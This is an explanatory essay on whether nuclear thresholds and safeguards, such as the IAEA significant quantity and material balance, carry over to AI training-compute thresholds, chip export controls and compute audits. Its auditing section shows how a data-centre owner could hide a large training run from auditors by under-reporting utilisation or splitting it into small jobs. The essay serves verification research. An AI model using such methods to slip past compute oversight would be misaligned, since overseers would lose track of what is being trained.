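# How far thresholds for physical materials transfer to AI compute

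## Thresholds for materials and for computing

A quantity threshold is the amount of something above which a law or treaty imposes a duty. Laws on nuclear material and dangerous chemicals have relied on such thresholds for decades. Someone who holds more than a stated mass or concentration has to report it, admit inspectors or apply for a licence. Since 2023 governments have also written thresholds into rules on artificial intelligence, based on the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model. Training is the long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it produces useful text, code or images. Some treaty proposals would go further and cap the computing used for training. Whether the older practice supports the newer one depends first on what each kind of threshold measures and what happens when someone crosses it.

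### Material thresholds

A material threshold is a mass or concentration of a substance above which legal duties or limits apply. The best-known nuclear figure is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make one explosive device. It is set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below 20 percent.

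The uranium figures count only uranium-235, so the total mass of uranium is larger. At 90 percent enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235; at 20 percent, 125 kg of uranium contains the same amount. At 5 percent, a common level for reactor fuel, 1,500 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, explains that the significant quantity allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and manufacture. It is therefore not the least material that will make a bomb, though people often take it for that. The IAEA itself warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The United States Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number.

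The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections. Its goal for each facility has two parts. Inspectors must check enough to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more over a material balance period, the interval between two full stock-takings, and that nobody produced or separated weapons-usable material there without declaring it. They must also visit often enough to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity in one abrupt step during the year. The required frequency depends on how quickly a state could turn the missing material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist, that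 the process works and that every non-nuclear part of the device is ready.

Changing the threshold therefore changes the inspectors' workload. Moore estimates that if the IAEA cut the plutonium threshold from 8 kg to 4 kg, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which would strain an agency that is already short of money.

A state comes under the rules whether or not it holds a significant quantity. Under the model agreement in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use, down to amounts far too small for a weapon. The agreement classifies the places that hold this material partly by quantity, measured in effective kilograms. Reactors, enrichment plants and several other kinds of installation are "facilities" whatever they hold. Any other location is a facility if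 it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. Otherwise it is a "location outside facilities", and the state must still supply information about it. The effective kilogram is a weighted unit. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the mass is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is about 1.2 kg of uranium at 90 percent and 400 kg at 5 percent.

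In nuclear practice, the agreement covers the material, the effective kilogram helps to sort locations, and the significant quantity determines how intensively inspectors check. Compute thresholds mostly determine who is covered at all.

### FLOP and training compute

Computing has no mass, so lawmakers measure it by counting operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as an integer scaled by an exponent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives the example of 12.345, stored as 12345 × 10^-3. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast a chip performs them. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate corresponds to the car's speed.

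Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, to show how rate relates to total. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a year to reach 10^26. In practice the runs would take longer, because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

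A developer can work out the total from its own records of chips, hours and achieved speed. An outsider usually lacks those and estimates the total from the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

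Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article on the European rules. The total is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 usual in American laws, so the same model is covered by the EU rules but not by American laws that use the higher threshold.

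A developer can also use the formula before training starts. For a model with 405 billion parameters, training on about 4.1 trillion tokens would take 10^25 operations, and about 41 trillion would take 10^26. The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token, and it covers only a single main training run. What other computing a developer must add to the total is a legal question.

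### Compute thresholds in law in December 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. The most prominent one in force is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and classes some of them as models "with systemic risk", which could have a large effect on the Union's market or public. The European Commission's *Article 51*, from the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities of this class when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents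 and keep the model secure.

The European Commission uses a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It looks for at least 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video and to perform many distinct tasks competently (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). By the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative, so a model may qualify below it or fail to qualify above it. Providers of any general-purpose model must, among other duties, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (European Commission, 2025).

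The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties on high-risk systems, a category separate from general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments did not suspend the obligations on general-purpose models. They also left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, although critics had already called it out of date.

American rules began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and Pistillo and colleagues call it the first working example of a compute threshold. Companies had to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing training runs of that size, report how they protected the resulting model, and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Under a second kind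 of compute threshold, anyone who possessed a computing cluster capable of more than a certain number of operations per second had to report it, whatever they used it for. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order ended. California's legislature had already used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In its final form, that bill also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. A narrower California law, SB 53, took its place in 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its heavier duties only to those that also meet a revenue test. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three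 state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and states were legislating without one (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A Utah bill with the same threshold failed earlier in the year after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

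Legal scholars in China have circulated a draft AI law with criteria for a "critical" model that include compute, parameters and scale of use. The draft sets no numerical threshold and remains a proposal.

### Why legislators chose compute

In recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the European legislators said they wanted a threshold that strongly predicts a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. They called the FLOP threshold an initial figure to be adjusted later, and wanted capability benchmarks to supplement it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models.

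Legal and policy researchers have made the case at greater length, and much of it is practical. A regulator can express compute as a single number, and a developer can calculate that number cheaply. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, as the Llama arithmetic shows, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. An outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, may be able to confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's methods. And because computing on this scale costs millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler make all these points, and Pistillo and colleagues make nearly the same ones. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so they should not count as two independent findings.

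Heim and Koessler also concede that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They regard the details as unimportant as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30 percent disagreement over a total equals roughly ten weeks of growth. That matters little to a regulator who wants to catch the leading models as a class, but it matters a good deal to a developer whose model is near the threshold, because it can determine whether the duties apply.

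The remaining reason is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. More compute lowers loss, and models with lower loss tend to have greater ability. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails, partly because more people will rely on it. Each of these links is weaker than the one before. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, but particular abilities sometimes arrive in what Pistillo and colleagues call "surprising leaps". Harm depends on many things besides ability, including who uses the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

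For that reason, even defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that they measure risk. Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, because some models trained with enormous amounts of compute may be harmless and some trained with little may be dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts that compute works as a proxy at all and expects fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly.

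Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare compute thresholds with risk and capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is too much. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. Estimates of AI risk are currently too unreliable to support such a rule. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, such as whether it can help a novice break into a computer network. It tracks risk better than compute does, but it needs a model to test. A compute threshold tracks risk worst of the three but is available earliest. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination and early precautions, and use the other measures to decide what is safe enough.

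European law roughly follows this design. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider then has to evaluate it. A treaty that banned training above a fixed number of operations would rely far more on compute as a proxy for risk, because no later evaluation could clear a harmless model.

### Differences between the two

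The significant quantity is also a proxy. It is measured in kilograms and does not account for a state's intentions, and the IAEA applies it on the premise that the state may have the skills and plants needed to make a weapon. But plutonium and compute differ in ways that could affect how far nuclear experience applies to AI.

Inspectors can weigh stored plutonium and come back later to weigh it again. They can't count a training run's operations directly once the run has ended, so they have to rely on records, the electricity bill and the trained model.

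The IAEA's uranium figures of 25 kg and 75 kg date from 1980 and are still in use. AI training methods improve over much shorter periods, and developers now need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. Because of this rise in algorithmic efficiency, 10^25 FLOP can now produce a more capable model than before.

Any accurate scale gives the same mass for a material, but a model's training compute depends on which calculations are counted. Developers also run experiments, generate training data with older models, and refine the model after its main training run, so a rule must specify whether to count that work. A finished model can also use more computing for each question it answers.

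Finally, anyone who wants 8 kg of plutonium has to make it or take it from someone else, who then no longer has it. A training run produces a file of weights, the numbers the model learned, and this file can be copied. Anyone who obtains a copy has the model without performing any of the operations that the threshold counts, and the original owner still has it.

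## Deciding what the material precedent is meant to supply

People who appeal to nuclear practice in AI policy want different things from it. Some want support for a fixed numerical threshold. Others want a rule for deciding whom to examine, a way to keep accounts, a way to withhold a scarce input, or an agency with inspectors. Nuclear law contains all five, but the differences between plutonium and compute affect some of them more than others.

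| Borrowed element | Nuclear form | AI form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 20 percent enrichment; 8 kg of plutonium | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Better algorithms change what the amount can produce |
| A trigger for scrutiny | More than one effective kilogram makes a location a facility | Crossing the threshold brings notification and testing | Some dangerous models may fall below it |
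| An accounting method | The material balance | Comparing a data centre's total computing with declared uses | Operations leave nothing to weigh |
| Control of a scarce input | Export controls on nuclear material and equipment | Export controls on advanced chips | Smuggling and rival suppliers |
| An inspecting institution | The IAEA | An international AI agency | Inspectors have no physical measure of a model's abilities |

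Suppose researchers find a method that halves the operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP can now do what used to take 2 × 10^25, so 10^25 FLOP no longer indicates the same level of danger. An auditor can still compare a data centre's total computing with its declared jobs, because that audit only counts operations. Export controls still limit how many chips a rival can get, but the rival now needs only half as many to reach the same performance.

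### Chips as uranium or as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) has an appendix comparing the nuclear and AI production chains. In the nuclear chain, miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise its share of uranium-235. In the AI chain, factories make chips, and data centres use them to train a model that falls above or below some level of capability. Both chains are slow and expensive, outsiders could monitor either one, and the products of both have peaceful and harmful uses.

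This version of the analogy treats chips as uranium. A footnote to the appendix offers a better fit: a chip does the processing, so it resembles a centrifuge, which separates uranium-235 from the rest, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. A government that thinks of chips as uranium will track them and limit who gets them, while one that thinks of them as centrifuges will also want to know what the data centre is doing and how fast it could do something worse. Nuclear inspectors watch enrichment capacity closely because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A similar figure can be calculated for compute. Ten thousand A100 chips running at their rated speed would take about 37 days to perform 10^25 operations.

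In both versions of the analogy, training compute corresponds to the work the centrifuges did, and the model's capability corresponds to the uranium's enrichment. A threshold in FLOP is therefore closer to a limit on enrichment work than to the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium, which is an amount of material.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails in several ways. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and many inspection techniques would not work on them because those techniques depend on radioactivity. Enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable model. Published weights have no nuclear parallel, since even a published bomb design is of little use without the material.

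They still find the precedent encouraging, because few states have acquired nuclear weapons and no terrorist has used one. They give the nuclear regime "some credit" for this. The record doesn't support much more than that, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also held states back. The regime also took decades to develop, largely in response to crises.

### Triggers and accounts

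A trigger only has to identify which cases need a closer look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses compute this way. A company planning a training run above the threshold would notify the government and submit a risk assessment, and might eventually have to wait for approval. A company below the threshold would skip those steps, although both would test their models before release. Belfield accepts that capability would be a more direct trigger, but a test after training may come too late, because someone could already have stolen the model.

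The IAEA is less of a precedent for threshold-triggered inspections than the comparison suggests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the agency's routine inspections as scheduled, with a frequency that depends on the type of facility, how much material it holds and how much passes through. The agency can also call a special inspection when it lacks the information to do its job. Neither kind of inspection is a response to a state crossing a numerical threshold. The effective kilogram, which helps determine which locations count as facilities, is a closer parallel.

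A policymaker can also replace the trigger and keep other parts of the scheme. OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that something like the IAEA should inspect efforts above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national regulation in the United States, with rules it describes as "capability-based".

Accounting is easier to transfer. Sastry and colleagues use the term for a large part of nuclear control, in which officials record who makes nuclear material, where it goes, and how its holders use and dispose of it, and then check the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an equivalent called compute accounting. A verifier estimates the total computing done in a cluster and works out how much of it the owner's declared jobs explain. If they explain nearly all of it, the owner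 cannot have run a large secret job there.

This method does not depend on 10^25 FLOP, or any other figure, being a good measure of danger, so the usual objections to compute as a proxy do not apply to it. Its weakness is that it covers only the clusters in the account. It would miss a hidden data centre, just as a nuclear inspector's material balance misses an undeclared enrichment plant.

### Whether chips are scarce enough to control

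Controlling an input works only if people cannot easily get it elsewhere. Economists call such an input excludable. Belfield argues that chips meet this test better than nuclear goods do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports, lists goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. By contrast, many steps in producing advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

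Sastry and colleagues make the same comparison, but Belfield was one of that paper's primary authors, so the two works are not independent evidence. Belfield also presents it as a comparison with fissile material, but the 6 to 59 manufacturers in the figures make dual-use goods. The figures are some evidence that a government would find it easier to restrict the tools for making chips than many of the tools for making a bomb. They are not evidence that chips are harder to obtain than plutonium, which has no open market.

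Belfield bases a treaty proposal on this concentration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. The proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would likewise bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not comply with a new AI agency's safeguards. It would leave nearly all computing unaffected, because these chips make up roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. States would have a reason to keep complying, because chips go out of date quickly and states would need to buy more.

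Kahn and Horowitz take the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get without them. They argue that AI has no such input. They accept that compute comes closest, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips using machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. But they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, expect Chinese companies to be able to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms improve performance without better chips.

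Belfield addressed some of these points in September 2024, nine months before Kahn and Horowitz. He held that smuggling was small by most assessments and that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. He also conceded that the proposals would lose much of their appeal if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Much of the disagreement is thus about how many chips are smuggled and how long the present suppliers will keep their lead, both of which change over time.

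The two sides are closer than they seem on what controls can achieve. Kahn and Horowitz say that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that compute controls may affect when others gain a capability rather than whether they do. The nuclear regime has the more ambitious aim of keeping most states from ever building a bomb, so its successes are weak evidence for a chip regime that can only delay competitors.

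Kahn and Horowitz also object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb. Withholding chips therefore does more harm, because most buyers want them for benign work. Chemical weapons regulators have more experience with this problem, because they control precursors, the chemicals used to make a weapon, and many of these have ordinary industrial uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view that precursor control is a strong analogy for compute governance, and on this point precursor control looks like a better model than plutonium control.

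Kahn and Horowitz's remaining objection is that AI gains strategic value gradually. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. The significant quantity matters because it marks the step from no bomb to one, and nothing comparable happens at 10^25 operations. This is a serious problem for a treaty that caps training, because its drafters would have to explain why developers must stop at that point and not at half or twice the amount. A reporting rule meant to track the largest runs needs no such explanation. Kahn and Horowitz accept that "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, might one day create a sharp step, but they regard the idea as unproven.

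### What an inspecting agency could inspect

Belfield's proposed agency would have three tasks, all taken from the IAEA: setting safeguards standards, monitoring compliance, and spreading the benefits of the technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the IAEA as a role model, and points to its discovery of undeclared enrichment in Iran in the early 2000s and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. North Korea later built nuclear weapons anyway, so its case is good evidence both that inspectors can catch a state cheating and that catching it may not be enough to stop it.

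*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. AI capabilities have no physical equivalent, so an inspector may have to match a system's abilities in order to judge them. This would be a serious obstacle for an agency that certified models as safe, but not for one that counted chips and checked them for tampering. Belfield similarly replies to critics who call AI intangible software that training requires huge amounts of equipment and electricity, even though the trained model is intangible.

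The time needed to build institutions is a harder problem for these proposals. The IAEA opened in 1957 with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that comparable AI institutions might take years or decades to build. Kahn and Horowitz would prefer to work through existing bodies and standards, and offer the International Civil Aviation Organization as one model.

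### Uses that need no close resemblance

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many use that history for purposes other than copying a nuclear rule. Some borrow concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because both would perish. One proposal adapts it into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Other works use nuclear history as a warning. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead, and AI treaties that freeze one country's advantage may meet the same response. Others cite the plans of the 1940s to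 show that governments once seriously discussed ideas that now sound extreme, such as an international monopoly over a dangerous technology.

None of this requires compute to behave like uranium. As Hatz points out, it is useful to find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The review is less useful for deciding whether such a policy would succeed, because Hatz selected works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, which favours writers who thought the comparison worthwhile. A warning or a borrowed concept can also improve the design of a compute threshold without giving any reason to have one.

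### Natural lines and negotiated lines

A common argument against borrowing the number itself is that nuclear thresholds follow from physics, while compute thresholds follow from convention. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need finite physical inputs, but see "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses only in nuclear technology. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, but the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

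Uranium has a helpful gap between the enrichment levels used for power and for weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, power reactors commonly use fuel at 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is typically above 90 percent. An inspector who finds a plant enriching far beyond what its country's reactors need has a reason to ask questions. A count of operations doesn't similarly indicate what a model is for.

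Officials still had to choose where to draw the line within that gap. Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces the 20 percent line for highly enriched uranium to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the United States Atomic Energy Commission. The government wanted to export fuel for research reactors "of less than weapons grade", and Hafstad observed that nobody had officially decided what that meant.

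Hafstad put the lowest enrichment that could explode, even with an unlimited mass of uranium, at about 5 percent. He considered 10 percent safe in any quantity. For higher levels he estimated the least uranium that would make a one-kiloton weapon:

mass in kg ≈ 2 / C^1.7

where C is the fraction of uranium-235. The formula gives 34 kg at 19 percent, 31 kg at 20 percent and 28 kg at 21 percent, then falls steadily to 2.3 kg at 93 percent. Nothing special happens at 20 percent. The line does not mark a midpoint in effort either, since enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to 90 percent. Hafstad accepted 20 percent because research reactors could use such fuel without much loss of performance or much extra cost. To make up for the added risk, he recommended that no country hold more of it than the formula allowed.

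That second limit did not last. A common type of exported reactor held 20 to 30 kg of uranium at 20 percent in its core, so a single reactor could pass 31 kg once it had been refuelled and its spent fuel was in storage. In 1958 the United States also gave up the 20 percent rule and began to export weapons-grade uranium for research reactors, sending almost 18 tons by 1978. It then started a programme to return those reactors to low-enriched fuel, but did not revive the limit on mass. Civilian research reactors ran on weapons-grade fuel for decades, which also counts against Klyman and Piliero's claim that enrichment to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose.

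The significant quantities have also been disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the value for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg. Plutonium has no dividing line like uranium's at 20 percent enrichment. The IAEA's table, as Moore reproduces it, applies 8 kg to all plutonium with less than 80 percent plutonium-238, whether it came from a power station or a weapons programme.

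Drawing on the history of the IAEA, Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous use, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

The nuclear thresholds were negotiated but not arbitrary, because physics ruled out many choices. If Hafstad had proposed 60 percent, for example, then by his own formula less than 5 kg of the permitted fuel would have been enough for a weapon. Officials chose among the remaining options by weighing risk against the needs of reactor operators. Legislators who picked 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP can fairly say that the nuclear figures were compromises too, but the compute thresholds have a less stable basis, because training methods keep improving while the nuclear properties of uranium-235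 do not change.

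## Checking whether use can be audited

A threshold has little effect unless someone can find out who has crossed it. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over auditors of computing because plutonium that enters a plant must either stay there or leave. If it is neither in the plant nor in the shipping records, inspectors know to look for it.

### The material balance

Dissolving, heating or machining plutonium does not create or destroy any of it. Reactors do make and consume plutonium, and it decays slowly in storage, but operators can calculate those changes. The amount in a plant at the end of a period should therefore equal the amount at the start, plus what arrived, minus what left. Safeguards officials call any difference "material unaccounted for". Put into words, the formula in the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* is

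material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets comes from the plant's books, and the closing stock comes from a physical stock-taking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. Its books say 410 kg, but the stock-taking finds 409 kg:

(400 + 120 − 110) − 409 = 1 kg

The missing kilogram may be measurement error, because all four numbers are measurements. If each has a typical error of 0.3 percent, and the errors are independent, they combine to about 1.8 kg. Error alone would then produce an apparent loss of 1 kg or more about 29 percent of the time. With instruments three times as precise, the combined error falls to 0.6 kg and would produce such a loss only about 5 percent of the time, so a loss that large would be a good reason to investigate.

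Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes the general task as detecting a shift in a series of these balances, which is difficult when the shift is small compared with their usual scatter. An inspector can have a 95 percent chance of catching a loss, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent, only if the loss is at least about 3.3 times the typical error. To catch a loss of 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, at those rates, the typical error must be no more than about 2.4 kg.

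Large plants struggle to meet that standard because error grows with the amount they process. If a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 80 kg, and each measurement has an independent error of 0.3 percent, the errors partly cancel and the total is uncertain by 2.4 kg. That uses up the whole allowance, even without counting errors in measuring the shipments and the stock. If a badly calibrated instrument instead reads 0.3 percent high every time, the errors don't cancel and the total is wrong by 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

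Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, have this problem in practice. Workers dissolve the solid fuel assemblies and put the material through a series of chemical steps. *Material flow simulation in a nuclear chemical process* notes that measurement uncertainty at each stage limits what a simple balance can show. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of MIT concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at plants that process large amounts of plutonium.

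Accounting is much more precise where material comes in countable pieces, such as sealed fuel assemblies. The amount of material unaccounted for should then be exactly zero, and the Department of Energy treats any other result as a sign of a problem.

### Physical traces

A material balance covers only what a state has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the other tools inspectors use. Radiation detectors can expose a dummy substituted for real material, and laboratories analyse samples. Tamper-evident seals and cameras reduce the work, because the last measurement still holds if the seal is intact and the video shows nobody opening the container.

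Uranium and plutonium also leave physical traces beyond what the accounts record. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. The IAEA took such samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all three. Other states had told it about at least some of these sites.

Even a false declaration can help inspectors if it is detailed, because specific claims are easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the use listed in the shipping documents was filtering acid. Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor.

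Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, the agreements that cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. States that cheated, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, built secret facilities that ordinary safeguards missed. Good accounting probably discouraged states from diverting material from declared plants, but it did not stop them from building secret ones. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access.

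### An attempted balance for compute

In the same equation for a data centre, the opening stock is zero because no operations are left over from the previous quarter. The closing stock is also zero, whether the chips trained a declared model, trained a secret one or sat idle. Auditors therefore have no equivalent of the stock-taking that exposes false nuclear books. They can still use compute accounting, but both figures they compare come from records or estimates.

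The estimates can be very loose. Take a cluster of 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At peak speed it would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations. Real training falls well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. The total depends heavily on it:

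- at 30 percent utilisation, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
- at 50 percent utilisation, 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

An owner who achieved 50 percent utilization and reported 30 percent could hide a run of about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B twice, and nearly eight times the EU's threshold. Detailed logs would narrow the range of possible utilization, but auditors would have to get them from the owner.

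Even an exact total of the operations that chips performed would not show how many models they trained. A total just under 1.2 × 10^26 operations could be one run above the 10^26 threshold in American state laws, or twelve runs that each fall just short of the EU's 10^25 threshold. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, that somebody could disguise this training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

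The arithmetic is more useful for clearing small operators. A thousand of the same chips could not reach 10^25 operations in 90 days even at peak speed, so an auditor who knew only the number of chips could rule out a run of that size in that time. This is part of the appeal of limiting chip holdings directly.

### Substitutes and how ready they are

Compute rules have so far relied on figures that developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check them. The paper reviews 20 mechanisms that could help and grades each by the most advanced version anyone had publicly documented by April 2026. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no new science. "Needs research" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The most relevant ones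 for an audit are these:

| Substitute | What an auditor could learn | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips rented, hours used, power and network traffic | Deployable now |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is busy | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
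| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and whether anyone has altered them | Deployable now |
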